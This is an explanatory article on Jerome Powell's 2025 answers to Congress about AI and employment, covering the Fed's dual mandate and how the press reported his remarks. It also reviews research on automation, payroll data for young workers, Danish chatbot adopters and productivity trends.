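# Jerome Powell's answers to Congress on AI, jobs and the economy

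## The hearings and the Federal Reserve's two goals

Jerome Powell chaired the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the central bank of the United States, from February 2018 to May 2026. He is a lawyer by training and worked in investment banking and at the Treasury before joining the Fed's board in 2012, according to the Fed's official biography, *Jerome H. Powell*. As chair, he testified to Congress twice a year, and some members asked him whether artificial intelligence (AI) would destroy jobs and what the Fed would do about it. He gave his fullest answers on 24 and 25 June 2025. He said that AI might replace many jobs at first, that new technology has generally created jobs over time, and that nobody yet knew how large the effect would be or when it would come. He also said that help for people who lose their jobs would have to come from Congress and the private sector, because the Fed lacked the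 tools to provide it.

### Two goals and one interest rate

Congress has set the Fed two goals for monetary policy, maximum employment and stable prices, known together as the dual mandate. For stable prices, the Fed aims for inflation of 2 percent a year over the longer run. It has no fixed number for maximum employment, which is the highest level of employment that can last without pushing up inflation. Members of Congress often call this "full employment", though it leaves room for some joblessness because some people are always between jobs. In June 2025, with unemployment at 4.2 percent, Powell judged the labor market to be at or near maximum employment.

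Defining one goal in terms of the other raises the question of which comes first. This came up at the House hearing of 24 June, whose official record is the House Financial Services Committee's *The Federal Reserve's Semi-Annual Monetary Policy Report* (2026). French Hill, the Arkansas Republican who chairs the committee, called price stability "first among equals" and quoted a definition much like the one above from Loretta Mester, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland. Powell found the definition very reasonable. Juan Vargas, a California Democrat, later asked whether Powell was favoring prices. Powell said he was not, that the two goals are equal under the law, and that the definition does not rank employment below price stability.

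The Fed pursues both goals mainly through its policy rate, the federal funds rate, which banks charge each other for overnight loans. The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), the Fed's rate-setting body, sets a target range for it. When the FOMC lowers the range, borrowing tends to get cheaper across the economy. Households buy more houses and cars, firms invest more, and employers hire to meet the demand. A higher rate slows spending and hiring, which slows the rise in prices. When Marlin Stutzman, an Indiana Republican, asked Powell to give more weight to families who could not afford to move house, Powell replied that "we only have one tool for the whole economy". The Fed hears about housing, farming and manufacturing before each decision, but it sets the rate for the economy as a whole.

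Sometimes the two goals conflict because unemployment and inflation are both too high. Nydia Velázquez, a New York Democrat, asked what the Fed does then. Powell said it looks at which goal is further from its target and how quickly each is likely to return to it. He added that the Fed was not in that situation in June 2025.

The Fed considers where inflation and unemployment are heading as well as their current levels. In September 2024 the FOMC cut the policy rate by half a percentage point. It left the rate alone in June 2025, when inflation and unemployment were at about the same levels. Scott Fitzgerald, a Wisconsin Republican, asked Powell why the two decisions differed. Powell said that unemployment had risen by almost a full percentage point by September 2024, and that in modern times a rise of that size had always come before a recession. The policy rate was also higher then, at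 about 5.3 percent. By June 2025 unemployment was steady and forecasters expected inflation to rise.

### How a semiannual hearing runs

The Federal Reserve Act, which Congress amended in 1978 and again later, requires the Fed to report to Congress twice a year and to testify on the report, according to the House Financial Services Committee's staff memo for the June hearing, *The Federal Reserve's Semi-Annual Monetary Policy Report* (2025). The Monetary Policy Report covers the economy, the Fed's policy and the projections of FOMC members. The Fed sends it to the House Financial Services Committee and the Senate Banking Committee, and the chair testifies before each, usually on successive days and with the same prepared statement.

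The House hearing of 24 June 2025 lasted just under three hours. Four members made short opening statements, and Powell had five minutes to present his prepared statement. Then 33 members, Republicans and Democrats in turn, had five minutes each for both their questions and Powell's answers, and the committee chair cut Powell off mid-sentence several times. Powell's comments on AI were unscripted replies of a few sentences, often shorter than the questions.

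Members can also send questions for the record, which the witness answers in writing after the hearing. In June 2025 they had five legislative days to submit them, and the House record lists written responses to nine members.

These were Powell's last semiannual hearings. The Federal Reserve's list has no report between June 2025 and July 2026, when the next chair, Kevin Warsh, testified. In January 2026 the Department of Justice served the Fed with grand jury subpoenas over Powell's Senate testimony of the previous June, which partly concerned the renovation of Fed buildings. In *Statement by Federal Reserve Chair Jerome H. Powell* (2026), Powell called this action unprecedented and part of the administration's "threats and ongoing pressure". Bloomberg Government's *Powell Declined to Speak Before Senate Banking Panel* (2026) reports that Powell then declined to testify at a Senate hearing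 planned for 11 February, according to the committee's chairman, Tim Scott. In September 2026 the Fed's watchdog cleared Powell in its renovation inquiry (Brown, 2026, *Fed watchdog clears former chair Powell in renovation probe*).

### The economy in June 2025

The members who asked about AI and jobs in June 2025 did so at a time of low unemployment. Powell (2025), in *Semiannual Monetary Policy Report to the Congress*, the prepared statement as the Fed published it, gave these figures:

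| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Unemployment rate, May 2025 | 4.2% |
| Inflation, 12 months to May 2025 | 2.3% |
| Inflation without food and energy, same period | 2.6% |
| Policy rate, target range since the start of 2025 | 4.25 to 4.5% |
| Average monthly job gains, January to May 2025 | 124,000 |
| Economic growth in 2024 | 2.5% |

Sources disagree on the monthly job gains Powell reported. The Fed's text of his statement gives 124,000, as does the copy for the Senate, *Statement by Jerome H. Powell* (Powell, 2025). The official House record of his spoken statement gives 224,000, as does at least one commercial transcript, so either Powell misspoke or the transcribers misheard. The House record has at least one other error, a deadline of 29 January 2025 for Powell to answer written questions that were asked five months later.

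With employment about where the Fed wanted it and inflation a little above target, the argument was over when to cut the policy rate. Several Republicans wanted a cut soon. Powell conceded that the data so far would support one, but said the FOMC was waiting because forecasters inside and outside the Fed expected President Trump's tariffs (taxes on imported goods) to raise prices over the summer. He said cuts would come sooner if those price increases did not appear or if the labor market weakened.

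Tariffs and interest rates dominated the questions in both chambers. *Fed Chair Powell returns to Capitol Hill to testify* (Rugaber, 2025), which covered the Senate hearing, led with Powell's warning about tariffs and inflation and some Republican senators' suggestion that he was biased against the tariffs. AI was a side topic. It came up in the turns of two of the 33 House members, and Powell raised it himself in one of them. Neither his prepared statement for June nor the one from February 2025 mentions AI. He read the February statement out in the Senate, and it appears in Rev's commercial transcript, *Powell Testifies Before the Senate Banking Committee*.

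### Where growth comes from

One piece of arithmetic lies behind much of what Powell said about AI. Maria Salazar, a Florida Republican, asked on 24 June what deportations would do to economic growth. Powell answered that growth has two sources: more people working, and more output from each hour that they work, which economists call labor productivity. Total output is hours worked multiplied by output per hour, and for small changes the growth rates simply add up:

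growth of output ≈ growth of the labor force + growth of labor productivity

The labor force can stand in for hours worked as long as unemployment and the length of the working week stay about the same. Suppose the labor force grows by 0.5 percent in a year and productivity by 1.5 percent. Output then grows by about 0.5 + 1.5 = 2 percent. The exact figure is 2.01 percent, since 1.005 × 1.015 ≈ 1.0201.

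If the labor force stops growing, the economy in this example grows by only 1.5 percent unless productivity speeds up. Salazar was worried about this case, which led Powell to mention AI as a possible source of faster productivity growth. Powell told Salazar that a country with a slow-growing population could still have the highest earnings per person, though its total output might fall behind.

The growth in hours worked is roughly the growth in output minus the growth in productivity. If productivity rises by 3 percent in a year and output by only 2 percent, hours fall by about 1 percent. If output rises by 4 percent instead, hours rise by about 1 percent. So a technology that lets each worker produce more can go with either more work or less, depending on how much more people buy. The formula can't be used to predict which will happen or whose jobs will be lost.

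### Why Powell kept out of policy debates

Members of both parties tried on 24 June to get Powell's opinion of government policy, mostly without success. David Scott, a Georgia Democrat, asked several times whether the president had a coherent tariff policy, and finally whether Powell was afraid of the president. Powell said it would be inappropriate to comment. Janelle Bynum, an Oregon Democrat, had counted 19 changes to the tariffs and asked whether they made it harder to keep prices stable. Her question was much closer to the Fed's own job, but Powell would not judge that either. On immigration, he told Salazar that "nobody put us in charge", and he was reluctant to discuss with Vicente Gonzalez, a Texas Democrat, what removing undocumented workers would cost the economy. When Sean Casten, an Illinois Democrat, asked about cuts to a financial research office in the Republican budget bill,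 Powell declined to take a position on the bill.

Powell's reason was the Fed's independence. Congress sets the Fed's goals and lets it choose the means, which Powell described to Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, as "instrument independence, but not goal independence". Elected politicians therefore cannot order the Fed to lower interest rates. In return, Powell said, the Fed has to stay out of matters that Congress has not assigned to it. He told Gonzalez that the Fed remains independent by sticking to its own work, and told Monica De La Cruz, a Texas Republican, that straying into other fields, especially climate policy, would put that independence at risk.

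There is also an economic argument for the Fed's independence. Powell told Brittany Pettersen, a Colorado Democrat, that long-term interest rates depend on whether people believe the Fed will bring inflation back to 2 percent. If they came to doubt it, those rates would rise, and the historical record suggests that lost credibility is hard to win back.

Some Republicans thought that Powell applied the rule selectively. Hill recalled that Powell had declined to comment on President Biden's spending plans in February 2021, and asked why he was now commenting on tariffs. A day later, *Moreno Hammers Fed Chair Powell on Trump Trade Hypocrisy* (2025), a release from Senator Bernie Moreno's office, made the same complaint more harshly, accusing Powell of repeated public attacks on the president's trade agenda. Powell told Hill that the Fed has no view on the tariffs themselves, but that inflation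 is its business whatever the cause. The distinction is fair but hard to keep to, because a forecast that a policy will raise prices is bound to sound like criticism to the people who made the policy.

A Fed chair can discuss how many jobs AI might eliminate, because that bears directly on maximum employment, but deciding who should retrain or support the people affected is up to elected officials.

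Powell did make exceptions. He said more than once that the federal budget was on an unsustainable path, adding that earlier chairs had traditionally gone that far and no further. He also defended government statistics. Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, asked about staff losses and a proposed $56 million budget cut at the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which produces the monthly employment figures. Powell said he was not yet concerned about the data but disliked the direction, and he called better measurement of the economy "a smart investment". The Fed would depend on the same figures to see whether people were losing their jobs to AI.

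## What Powell told Congress about AI

Powell was the first to mention AI at the House hearing of 24 June 2025, as a possible remedy for a shortage of workers. Later in the hearing, Representative Bill Foster asked about it as a threat to jobs, and two senators asked about AI the next day. Powell gave much the same answers each time. He expected AI to matter a great deal but would not say when, and he left open what the Fed would do if job losses came quickly.

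### Salazar and the shortage of workers

Maria Salazar asked whether the United States would have enough workers between 2025 and 2035, since Americans are having too few children. Powell said that labor economists think the native-born population will probably not meet the demand. Salazar asked what would happen then. Powell said that a big increase in productivity would mean "we do not need as many workers", and that AI could bring widespread productivity gains. He added, "I would not count on that, but it is a possibility."

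Salazar asked him twice to confirm this, and then asked why. According to the record published by the House Financial Services Committee, Powell answered that technologies that raise productivity typically take a long time to be adopted, and that the gains take a while longer to show. A law firm might buy an AI system this year, spend the next year working out which documents to trust it with, and only then handle more cases with the same staff. Powell thought the gains from AI "are coming" but might take longer than expected or be smaller at first.

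Salazar then asked whether the economy would fail to grow in the meantime. Powell said yes, and brought up the people who make immigration policy. A few minutes earlier he had told her, more precisely, that growth would slow. He didn't estimate how large the gains from AI might be or how many years they would take, and Salazar didn't ask him to.

Neither of them mentioned that if AI lets the economy produce the same amount with fewer workers, that helps a country that is short of workers and hurts one that isn't.

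### Foster and the playbook

Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, was worried about the second case. He told Powell that the leaders of the top AI firms were predicting that a majority of entry-level white-collar jobs would be gone within one to two years. He said companies were already selling products meant to do this, and he expected small and medium-sized businesses to use them to eliminate their back offices. He also cited a round of layoffs at Microsoft in which, by his account, 40 percent of those laid off were programmers and perhaps another 20 percent supervised programmers. He asked what analysis the Fed was doing of this "job shock" and how it would affect the dual mandate.

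Powell said that economists everywhere were studying what AI might do to employment, and that the Fed both used that research and produced its own. He named no study and gave no estimate. He could not say with great confidence what would happen, but thought AI might at first "replace a lot of jobs rather than just augmenting people's labor".

AI augments a bookkeeper's labor when she uses it to close the accounts in half the time, and replaces her when her employer gives it the accounts and dismisses her. The two can be hard to tell apart across a whole firm. If ten bookkeepers all become twice as fast and the firm has no more accounts than before, it needs only five of them, even though AI has augmented all ten. So even if AI mostly augments people, some may lose their jobs, depending on how much extra work there is.

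Powell then said that anyone who had used AI must be "kind of stunned" by it, and that experts expected AI systems to be far more capable in two years. He had heard the same predictions as Foster from chief executives, who told him that large staff cuts looked feasible. "I do not think we know that," he said. His caution is fair because executives know their own plans but don't know what their competitors will do or what new firms will hire people for, and those who sell AI have a reason to talk up what it can do.

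Powell had not said how a shock would affect the dual mandate, so Foster followed up by asking whether the Fed was developing a playbook for what it could do "with monetary or other policies". He argued that the Fed's job includes looking at tail risks, meaning unlikely events that would do great damage, and that this shock was hardly unlikely, since many chief executives thought it more likely than not. He added that law firms were already hiring fewer junior associates.

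Powell replied that the playbook was "really in your hands and in the private sector's hands". He said the Fed would continue trying to maximize employment while keeping prices stable, but that Foster was talking about "transitioning people into new jobs and new lives". Foster answered that AI might wipe out the new jobs too, before people finished retraining for them. He urged Powell to think about what he would do if the shock came, then moved on to check fraud.

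Powell addressed only the "other policies", which are mostly up to Congress. He did not respond to Foster's objection about retraining or say how the Fed would set its policy rate during such a shock, though Foster had asked explicitly about monetary policy.

### What he claimed about history

Powell also told Foster that, historically, new technology "generally" raises productivity and "creates new jobs over time", though it can be disruptive in the very short term. His claim leaves open the possibility that technology could sometimes reduce employment permanently.

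"Generally" allows for exceptions, and "over time" could mean five years or fifty. A technology can also create new jobs and still reduce the total, as it would if it created 60,000 and eliminated 100,000. Powell did not say that the people who lose their jobs get the new ones, which may be in another city or need other skills. He also did not say that AI would follow the historical pattern.

A pessimist about AI could accept this claim in full. That makes it easier to defend against the historical record, but also less reassuring than it sounds.

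Powell could have given Foster a better reply. He had told Salazar that new technology takes a long time to spread, and if that holds for the productivity gains from AI, it should hold for the job losses too, because firms can't replace many workers with systems they haven't yet learned to use. This argument would have directly challenged a forecast of one to two years, but Powell did not make it in the House.

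### The Senate hearing

At the Senate hearing of 25 June, Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, asked about the Fed's modeling. Lisa Blunt Rochester, a Delaware Democrat, said she was following up on his questions about changing technology. She asked Powell how AI had affected the economy so far and how the Fed was measuring its impact. *Blunt Rochester Questions Fed Chair Powell on Full Employment and AI* (2025), from her office, includes her first question about AI and Powell's answer.

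When Blunt Rochester asked about AI's impact so far, Powell said that the effects were "probably not great at this time". He meant small rather than bad, since he went straight on to how big the effects would be and how quickly they would come. He did not explain how the Fed was measuring them.

Much of the rest repeated what he had told Foster, including that people who have used AI are stunned by it and that experts expect far more within two years. On jobs he was a little more neutral than in the House the day before, when he had said that replacement might come first. This time he said AI could make people more productive, replace them, or do "a little bit of both, but it's going to be something".

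Powell told the senators that adoption would be slow. He said that the last phase of putting a technology to practical use "has tended to take longer than people expect", in remarks that the technology news site The Register reported and Slashdot's *Fed Chair Powell Says AI Is Coming For Your Job* (2025) reproduced. He saw "tremendous uncertainty" about the timing and about the medium-term and ultimate consequences.

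Powell also went further than he had in the House on the limits of the Fed's power. He said the Fed would watch what happened, but did not have the tools to deal with the social and labor market issues that "will arise from this". "We just have interest rates," he said. By saying "will", he seemed to take it for granted that there would be some problems, though he did not know how large they would be or when they would come.

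### Amodei's forecast

Blunt Rochester also raised a forecast by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei had told the news site Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years.

Foster had given Powell a stronger forecast the day before. He named no one, but if he had Amodei in mind, he had changed half of the jobs to a majority, five years to two, and "could" to "will". The shorter time limit matters most because, if Powell was right that businesses adopt technology slowly, a forecast for two years is much less likely to come true than one for five.

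Even Amodei's own version is far outside the Fed's recent experience. Unemployment was 4.2 percent at the time, so it would have to rise by about 6 to 16 percentage points. The Fed had cut interest rates by half a point in September 2024 after a rise of less than one point. Powell did not give the senators his own forecast and declined to predict how quickly the change would come.

### The question about full employment

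Blunt Rochester had also asked how the Fed would preserve its commitment to full employment when it updated its monetary policy framework, the statement of how it pursues its two goals. Powell talked almost entirely about interest rates. He said the Fed had last revised the framework in 2020, when rates were so low that any shock could force it to cut them to zero and leave them there for years. This was less of a danger with the policy rate at about 4.3 percent, so the 2020 changes were less relevant and the Fed would move back toward its earlier approach.

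This left open what full employment would mean if AI took over much of the work people now do. If many people lost their jobs to AI and didn't have the skills for the jobs on offer, the highest sustainable level of employment might fall, and the Fed could meet its goal with more people out of work.

### Other hearings and the written answers

A year earlier, at the hearing of 9 July 2024, Powell told senators that Fed officials were increasingly wary of what high borrowing costs might do to the labor market (Torres, 2024). The Fed could address this more familiar threat to jobs itself by cutting the policy rate, and it began to do so two months later.

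The Senate hearing of 11 February 2025 opened with disputes about bank regulation. According to Rev's transcript, Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the committee, pressed Powell about banks that had closed the accounts of cryptocurrency firms and other legal businesses. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, asked who was checking the largest banks now that the administration had halted work at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

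Powell sent written answers to nine House members after the June hearing, but not to Foster or Salazar. Foster therefore got no fuller reply about the playbook in those answers, and he could not ask again at a semiannual hearing in early 2026 because Powell did not have one.

### The headlines

Slashdot's headline, "Fed Chair Powell Says AI Is Coming For Your Job", is wrong about what Powell said. He told the senators that AI might replace people, make them more productive or do some of both, and the headline mentions only the first. The report under it is much more careful, and begins by saying that AI had not yet had a dramatic effect on the labor market and that the timeline was uncertain.

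Powell attributed his remarks about job losses to chief executives, and his expectations for the next two years to experts on AI. Some readers took the headline as a finding by the Fed, and one commenter on Slashdot argued that Powell was only passing on what his many analysts had worked out from the data. Powell had told Foster that the Fed did such research, but he did not cite any of it for his remarks about job losses.

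The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence may replace jobs soon, Fed Chairman Jerome Powell warns* is closer to the record and quotes the passage about replacing and augmenting almost exactly. But Powell did not say "soon", and the opening sentence is wrong to have him saying that AI might replace jobs on a large scale in the next few years. He said "at the beginning" and gave no date; the dates for the job losses came from Foster.

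The Examiner also reports that Powell said AI may lead to greater employment in the long run. His remark was about new jobs from new technology in general, and those jobs may or may not outnumber the old ones. The article quotes him as calling AI's effects "unknowable", but the official record has "unknown". Better data, which Powell favored, could reveal effects that are merely unknown.

Both articles make Powell sound more certain than he was, Slashdot's headline about the job losses and the Examiner's paraphrase about the recovery.

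### What he said after June 2025

Powell's later remarks focused more on the present. In September 2025, *Fed Boss Concerned About AI's Effect on Job Market* (Wilkins) reported that he said AI was affecting the labor force. At his press conference that month, he also drew attention to young people coming out of college (Fortune, 2025), who would normally fill the entry-level jobs that Foster and Amodei had in mind.

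The same month, Powell qualified his claim about history, saying that technological change has raised productivity and incomes since the Industrial Revolution when it was paired with education (Fortune, 2025). He cited *The Race Between Education and Technology*, in which the Harvard economists Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz argue that inequality widens when schooling fails to keep up with innovation. Powell said the United States had both fast innovation and declining inequality for a century because it gave more and more people the schooling to benefit from new technology. He said educational attainment then "kind of plateaued".

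Powell had not mentioned this condition to Foster in June. If he was right about it, the good results of the past depended partly on what governments did about schools, and may not recur without a similar effort. This fits his view that Congress is responsible for the playbook, but it makes the historical record a weaker reason for optimism.

By Powell's press conference in late October 2025, employers had become much more reluctant to hire. Powell said job creation was very low and unemployed people were very unlikely to find work. Futurism (2025) quotes him saying that a "significant number of companies" were laying people off or pausing hiring, and that their executives were often "talking about AI and what it can do". He added that the Fed was watching this "very carefully".

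Powell was now describing decisions that companies had already announced, whereas in June chief executives had told him what they might do one day. But he was still reporting the companies' own explanations, and an employer that cuts staff because sales are weak may prefer to attribute the cuts to AI. Futurism presents AI as the reason for the cuts, which goes further than the words it quotes.

Fortune (2025) used the phrase "AI hiring apocalypse" in the headline of its report on the press conference, but the layoff figures it cited from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas were much less dramatic. US employers had announced nearly 946,000 layoffs so far that year and had explicitly tied just over 17,000 of them to AI and another 20,000 to automation, together about 4 percent of the total. The count leaves out people whom companies never hired, so it can't show how much AI contributed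 to the low job creation that Powell described.

In March 2026 Powell discussed AI with nearly 400 economics students at Harvard. The moderator, David Moss, said that graduates no longer had the plentiful jobs of a couple of years earlier, and asked about AI's role. Powell acknowledged that the job market was challenging for young people, as Fortune (2026) reported, but he was more encouraging than he had been in Congress. He said that AI made him "much more productive" and that students should "master these new technologies", according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Fed Chair Jerome Powell says AI makes him “much more productive”* (2026), a blog post about the event.

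Powell had told Foster that adjusting to AI was a job for Congress and the private sector, and he was now telling students what they could do for themselves. The advice is sensible for any one student, but if employers are filling fewer entry-level jobs, a graduate who masters AI may simply get a job that would otherwise have gone to another graduate.

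## What history and employment data say about those answers

Three of Powell's claims can be checked: that new technology creates jobs over time, that businesses adopt it slowly, and that AI had done little to the economy by June 2025. The evidence supports all three reasonably well for the economy as a whole. The main exception is young people in the occupations most exposed to AI, whose employment was already falling behind when he testified.

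### Old tasks and new ones

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo explain in *Automation and New Tasks* (2019) how technology can keep eliminating jobs without work running out. Automation moves some tasks from people to machines, which lowers the demand for labor. But cheaper production lets customers buy more, so firms need more people for the tasks that machines can't do. Technology also creates new tasks that people do better. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that in the United States, new tasks roughly made up for automated ones in the four decades after the Second World War, but that since the late 1980s automation has sped up and new tasks have come more slowly. They infer this from changes in labor's share of income within industries, because there is no direct count of tasks.

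*New Frontiers* (2024), by David Autor, Caroline Chin and colleagues, traced the job titles that the Census Bureau has added to its lists since 1940 and found that most Americans now work in specialties that did not exist then. Until about 1980, the new specialties were mostly in middle-paid factory and office work. Since then, they have been mainly in well-paid professions and, to a lesser extent, low-paid services. A clerk who loses her job may therefore find that the new jobs require a degree she lacks or pay less than her old one.

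This is strong evidence that the economy keeps creating new kinds of work. It can't show that technology raised the total number of jobs, since nobody can observe how many there would have been without that technology. It also doesn't track particular people from old jobs to new ones.

Workers in the past sometimes waited decades for the benefits. In Britain, wages lagged far behind output per worker until about 1840, more than half a century into the Industrial Revolution. Someone who lost a trade in 1800 could easily have died before things improved, so benefits that come "over time" can come too late for the workers who were displaced.

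Foster's objection, that AI might take the new jobs too, is harder to test against history because no earlier technology could learn new jobs. A power loom could not learn whatever work a former weaver took up next, but a sufficiently general AI system might.

In *AI and the Economy* (2025), Fed Vice Chair Philip Jefferson drew a more guarded conclusion than Powell from the same history. He said that some workers had lost their jobs because of the personal computer and that new industries and occupations had followed. But he called AI's net effect on employment "highly uncertain".

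### A firm with 100 clerks

Suppose a firm has 100 clerks and AI halves the labor that each unit of output requires. The number of clerks it then needs is

clerks = 100 × ½ × (new output ÷ old output)

If output doubles, the firm still needs 100 clerks. If output rises by half, it needs 100 × ½ × 1.5 = 75, and 25 people need work elsewhere.

Whether output can double depends partly on the price. If wages are the firm's only cost and it passes the whole saving on to customers, the price halves, and customers must buy twice as much for the jobs to survive. If wages are half of its costs, the price falls by only a quarter, but customers must still buy twice as much. So the jobs are harder to save in businesses where labor is a small part of the cost.

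The firm could also double its output by taking customers from a rival that doesn't use AI. It would then keep all its clerks while the rival laid off some of its own, and a researcher who looked only at the first firm would find no job losses.

Powell's claim about history concerns the 25 workers. Customers who pay less for this firm's product can spend the savings on other things, which someone has to produce. New kinds of work may also employ some of the 25. The arithmetic doesn't show how long that takes or what the new jobs pay.

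### Why factories were slow to electrify

The classic study of slow adoption is *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) by the economic historian Paul David. Electric power was on sale in American cities in the early 1880s, but David found that it did little for manufacturing productivity until the 1920s.

Rinehart (2026) summarized in testimony to the Senate Banking Committee why factories were slow to benefit from electric motors. Manufacturers had arranged their factories around a large central engine, which drove the machines through belts. They gained little when they only replaced that engine with an electric motor. They gained more when they gave machines their own motors and laid out the factory to suit the work, which required new buildings and years of experiment.

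David's study shows why a delay can happen, but one case isn't enough to predict how long the next delay will be. Offices can get AI over the internet connections they already have, and people have adopted it quickly. Jefferson noted that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users within three years of its launch. Changing who does what in the office may still take much longer, so Powell's claim is more plausible for that change than for the first use of AI.

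### Young workers in American payroll records

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used monthly records from the payroll company ADP to study what AI is doing to employment now, which history can't show. Their main sample covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how far large language models could take over or speed up their tasks, then compared employment across the groups since November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

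Employment rose by about 6 percent in the whole sample and by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations, with no sign of widespread job losses. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 percent below where it would have been if it had kept pace with their employment in the other occupations (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

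By the same measure, the gap was already 15 percent in July 2025, a month after Powell told senators that AI's effects so far were probably small. He was right about the overall effect, because workers this young are less than a tenth of the sample. He could not have learned of the gap from this research, which Brynjolfsson and his colleagues first published that August.

The gap came from firms hiring fewer young people. Departures fell in exposed and less exposed occupations alike.

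The study also bears on Powell's distinction between augmenting and replacing workers. Using data on how people use Anthropic's Claude, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment had fallen in jobs where AI mostly does the task for the user. They found no similar decline in jobs where people mostly use AI to help with their own work, and employment of workers over 40 in those jobs had grown slightly faster.

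Exposed occupations differ from others in many ways besides AI. They employ more graduates, for example, and more of their work can be done at home. The researchers therefore re-estimated the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, allowing for several of these differences:

| Differences between occupations allowed for | Gap for ages 22 to 25, in percentage points |
|---|---|
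| None | −18 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 |
| Remote work | −15 |
| Share of college graduates | −9 |
| All three | −8 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, though they rose sharply in the months before ChatGPT appeared. Adjusting for education cuts the gap in half, and the last estimate is too imprecise to rule out a gap of zero. But that adjustment may also remove some of AI's own effect, since AI is especially good at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks. The true figure could lie anywhere between the estimates with and without it.

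Employment in exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic, so its later decline could also be a correction for overhiring. But the gain was gone by November 2022, and employment kept falling for more than three years afterward.

More seriously, the gap is much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations fell behind by about 13 percentage points in the ADP sample, but by only about 2 in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey. In professional, information and financial services, the gaps are similar, at 23 and 21 points. So the decline is probably real in white-collar industries, but applying the 19 percent figure to the whole economy would be a mistake.

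### Danish firms with and without chatbots

The payroll records show which occupations AI could affect, but not which employers use it. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) identifies those employers through a survey of 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024. The workers were in 11 occupations that AI was likely to affect early, such as accounting, customer support and software development. Humlum and Vestergaard linked the answers to official records of pay and hours, and compared workers who had adopted chatbots with similar workers who had not, before and after ChatGPT appeared.

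The estimated differences in earnings and hours were close to zero, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 2 percent, even for people who used chatbots every day. Denmark had the same decline in early-career employment in exposed occupations as the United States, but workplaces that encouraged chatbot use had not cut young workers any more than other workplaces had.

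This is the best evidence against blaming AI for the decline, but the records end in December 2024, and the American gap has widened a good deal since. Comparing adopters with non-adopters also misses anything that affects both. If AI-using firms take business from their rivals, or if firms that haven't adopted AI stop hiring juniors because they expect to adopt it, jobs disappear at workplaces that the study counts as unaffected.

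Humlum and Vestergaard also found some of the new tasks that Acemoglu and Restrepo's theory predicts. About 17 percent of chatbot users had taken on entirely new tasks because of the tools where employers promoted them, compared with about 8 percent where employers did not. The tasks included checking the AI's output and writing rules for its use. They added to existing jobs rather than creating new ones, and a better AI system might need less checking.

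Powell could have cited this research in June 2025. An earlier version, Humlum and Vestergaard's *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, was already circulating and described the economic effects as minimal.

Fed economists reached a similar view of the United States. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judged that AI's effects on the labor market were small and mixed, with some evidence of harm to early-career workers. They added that "most of the transition is likely still ahead of us".

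### How many businesses use AI

Estimates of how many businesses use AI vary widely. In the Census Bureau's survey, which covers mostly small businesses, about 17 percent used AI in March 2026. McKinsey's figure for November 2025 was 88 percent. Much of the gap probably comes from the different mix of companies surveyed. Use may also be higher than managers report, because some employees use AI without telling them, according to World Commerce Review's *What will AI mean for the labour market?*.

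All these figures count a firm where one person drafts emails with a chatbot the same as a firm that has rebuilt its customer service around AI. Carollo and colleagues concluded that most firms were using AI lightly or not at all. In November 2026, economists told Kevin Warsh, Powell's successor, that AI use was "wide but shallow" and that firms rather than the technology were setting the pace (Central Banking, *Firms, not tech, set pace of AI adoption, economists tell Warsh*, 2026). This is close to what Powell had said about adoption.

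The same economists warned that white-collar workers might face a "China shock", a reference to the many American manufacturing jobs lost to Chinese imports after 2000. Those losses were a small share of total US employment, but they were concentrated in particular towns, some of which did not recover for a decade or more. AI could likewise cause severe losses in a few occupations even if the economy as a whole adopts it slowly.

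AI itself has advanced quickly. Powell relayed experts' forecast that systems would be far more capable within two years. Less than a year and a half later, Carollo and colleagues cited models that complete increasingly long software tasks and the apparent resolution, with AI's help, of the Navier-Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. AI's capabilities are now well ahead of how most firms use it, so today's employment figures may be a poor guide to what happens when firms catch up.

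### Productivity

If firms were replacing workers with AI on a large scale, they would produce the same amount with fewer people, and output per hour would jump. Productivity figures are therefore a useful check on claims of mass job losses, but they are of little use for detecting losses in a small group such as young programmers.

US labor productivity grew by about 1.5 percent a year in the 2010s, roughly half its rate in the boom of 1995 to 2004, according to Syverson's *Understanding AI and Productivity* (2026). Growth has since picked up to about 2.5 percent. But CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* attributes the apparent boom to the business cycle, because it disappears after adjusting for how intensively firms use their existing workers and equipment. Carollo and colleagues noted that most of the pickup came before generative AI was in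 wide use. In early 2026, St. Louis Fed staff saw only a 25 percent chance that the economy had entered a period of high productivity growth (*How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality*).

Erik Brynjolfsson, who led the payroll study, is more optimistic. He argues that productivity follows a J-curve, in which firms first spend heavily on training and reorganization with little return, and the gains come later. *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reports that he thinks productivity growth doubled in 2025 and the "harvest phase" is beginning.

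Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan (2026), in *Monetary Policy During Technological Transformation*, also use the J-curve but place the economy near its start. They look at growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra hours and equipment don't explain, which has been about its usual rate. The J-curve is a reasonable theory but hard to refute with a few years of data, because weak productivity fits its early phase and strong productivity fits its later one.

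RAND points out that official statistics may also understate productivity growth, because statisticians struggle to account for improvements in quality and for free services such as chatbots.

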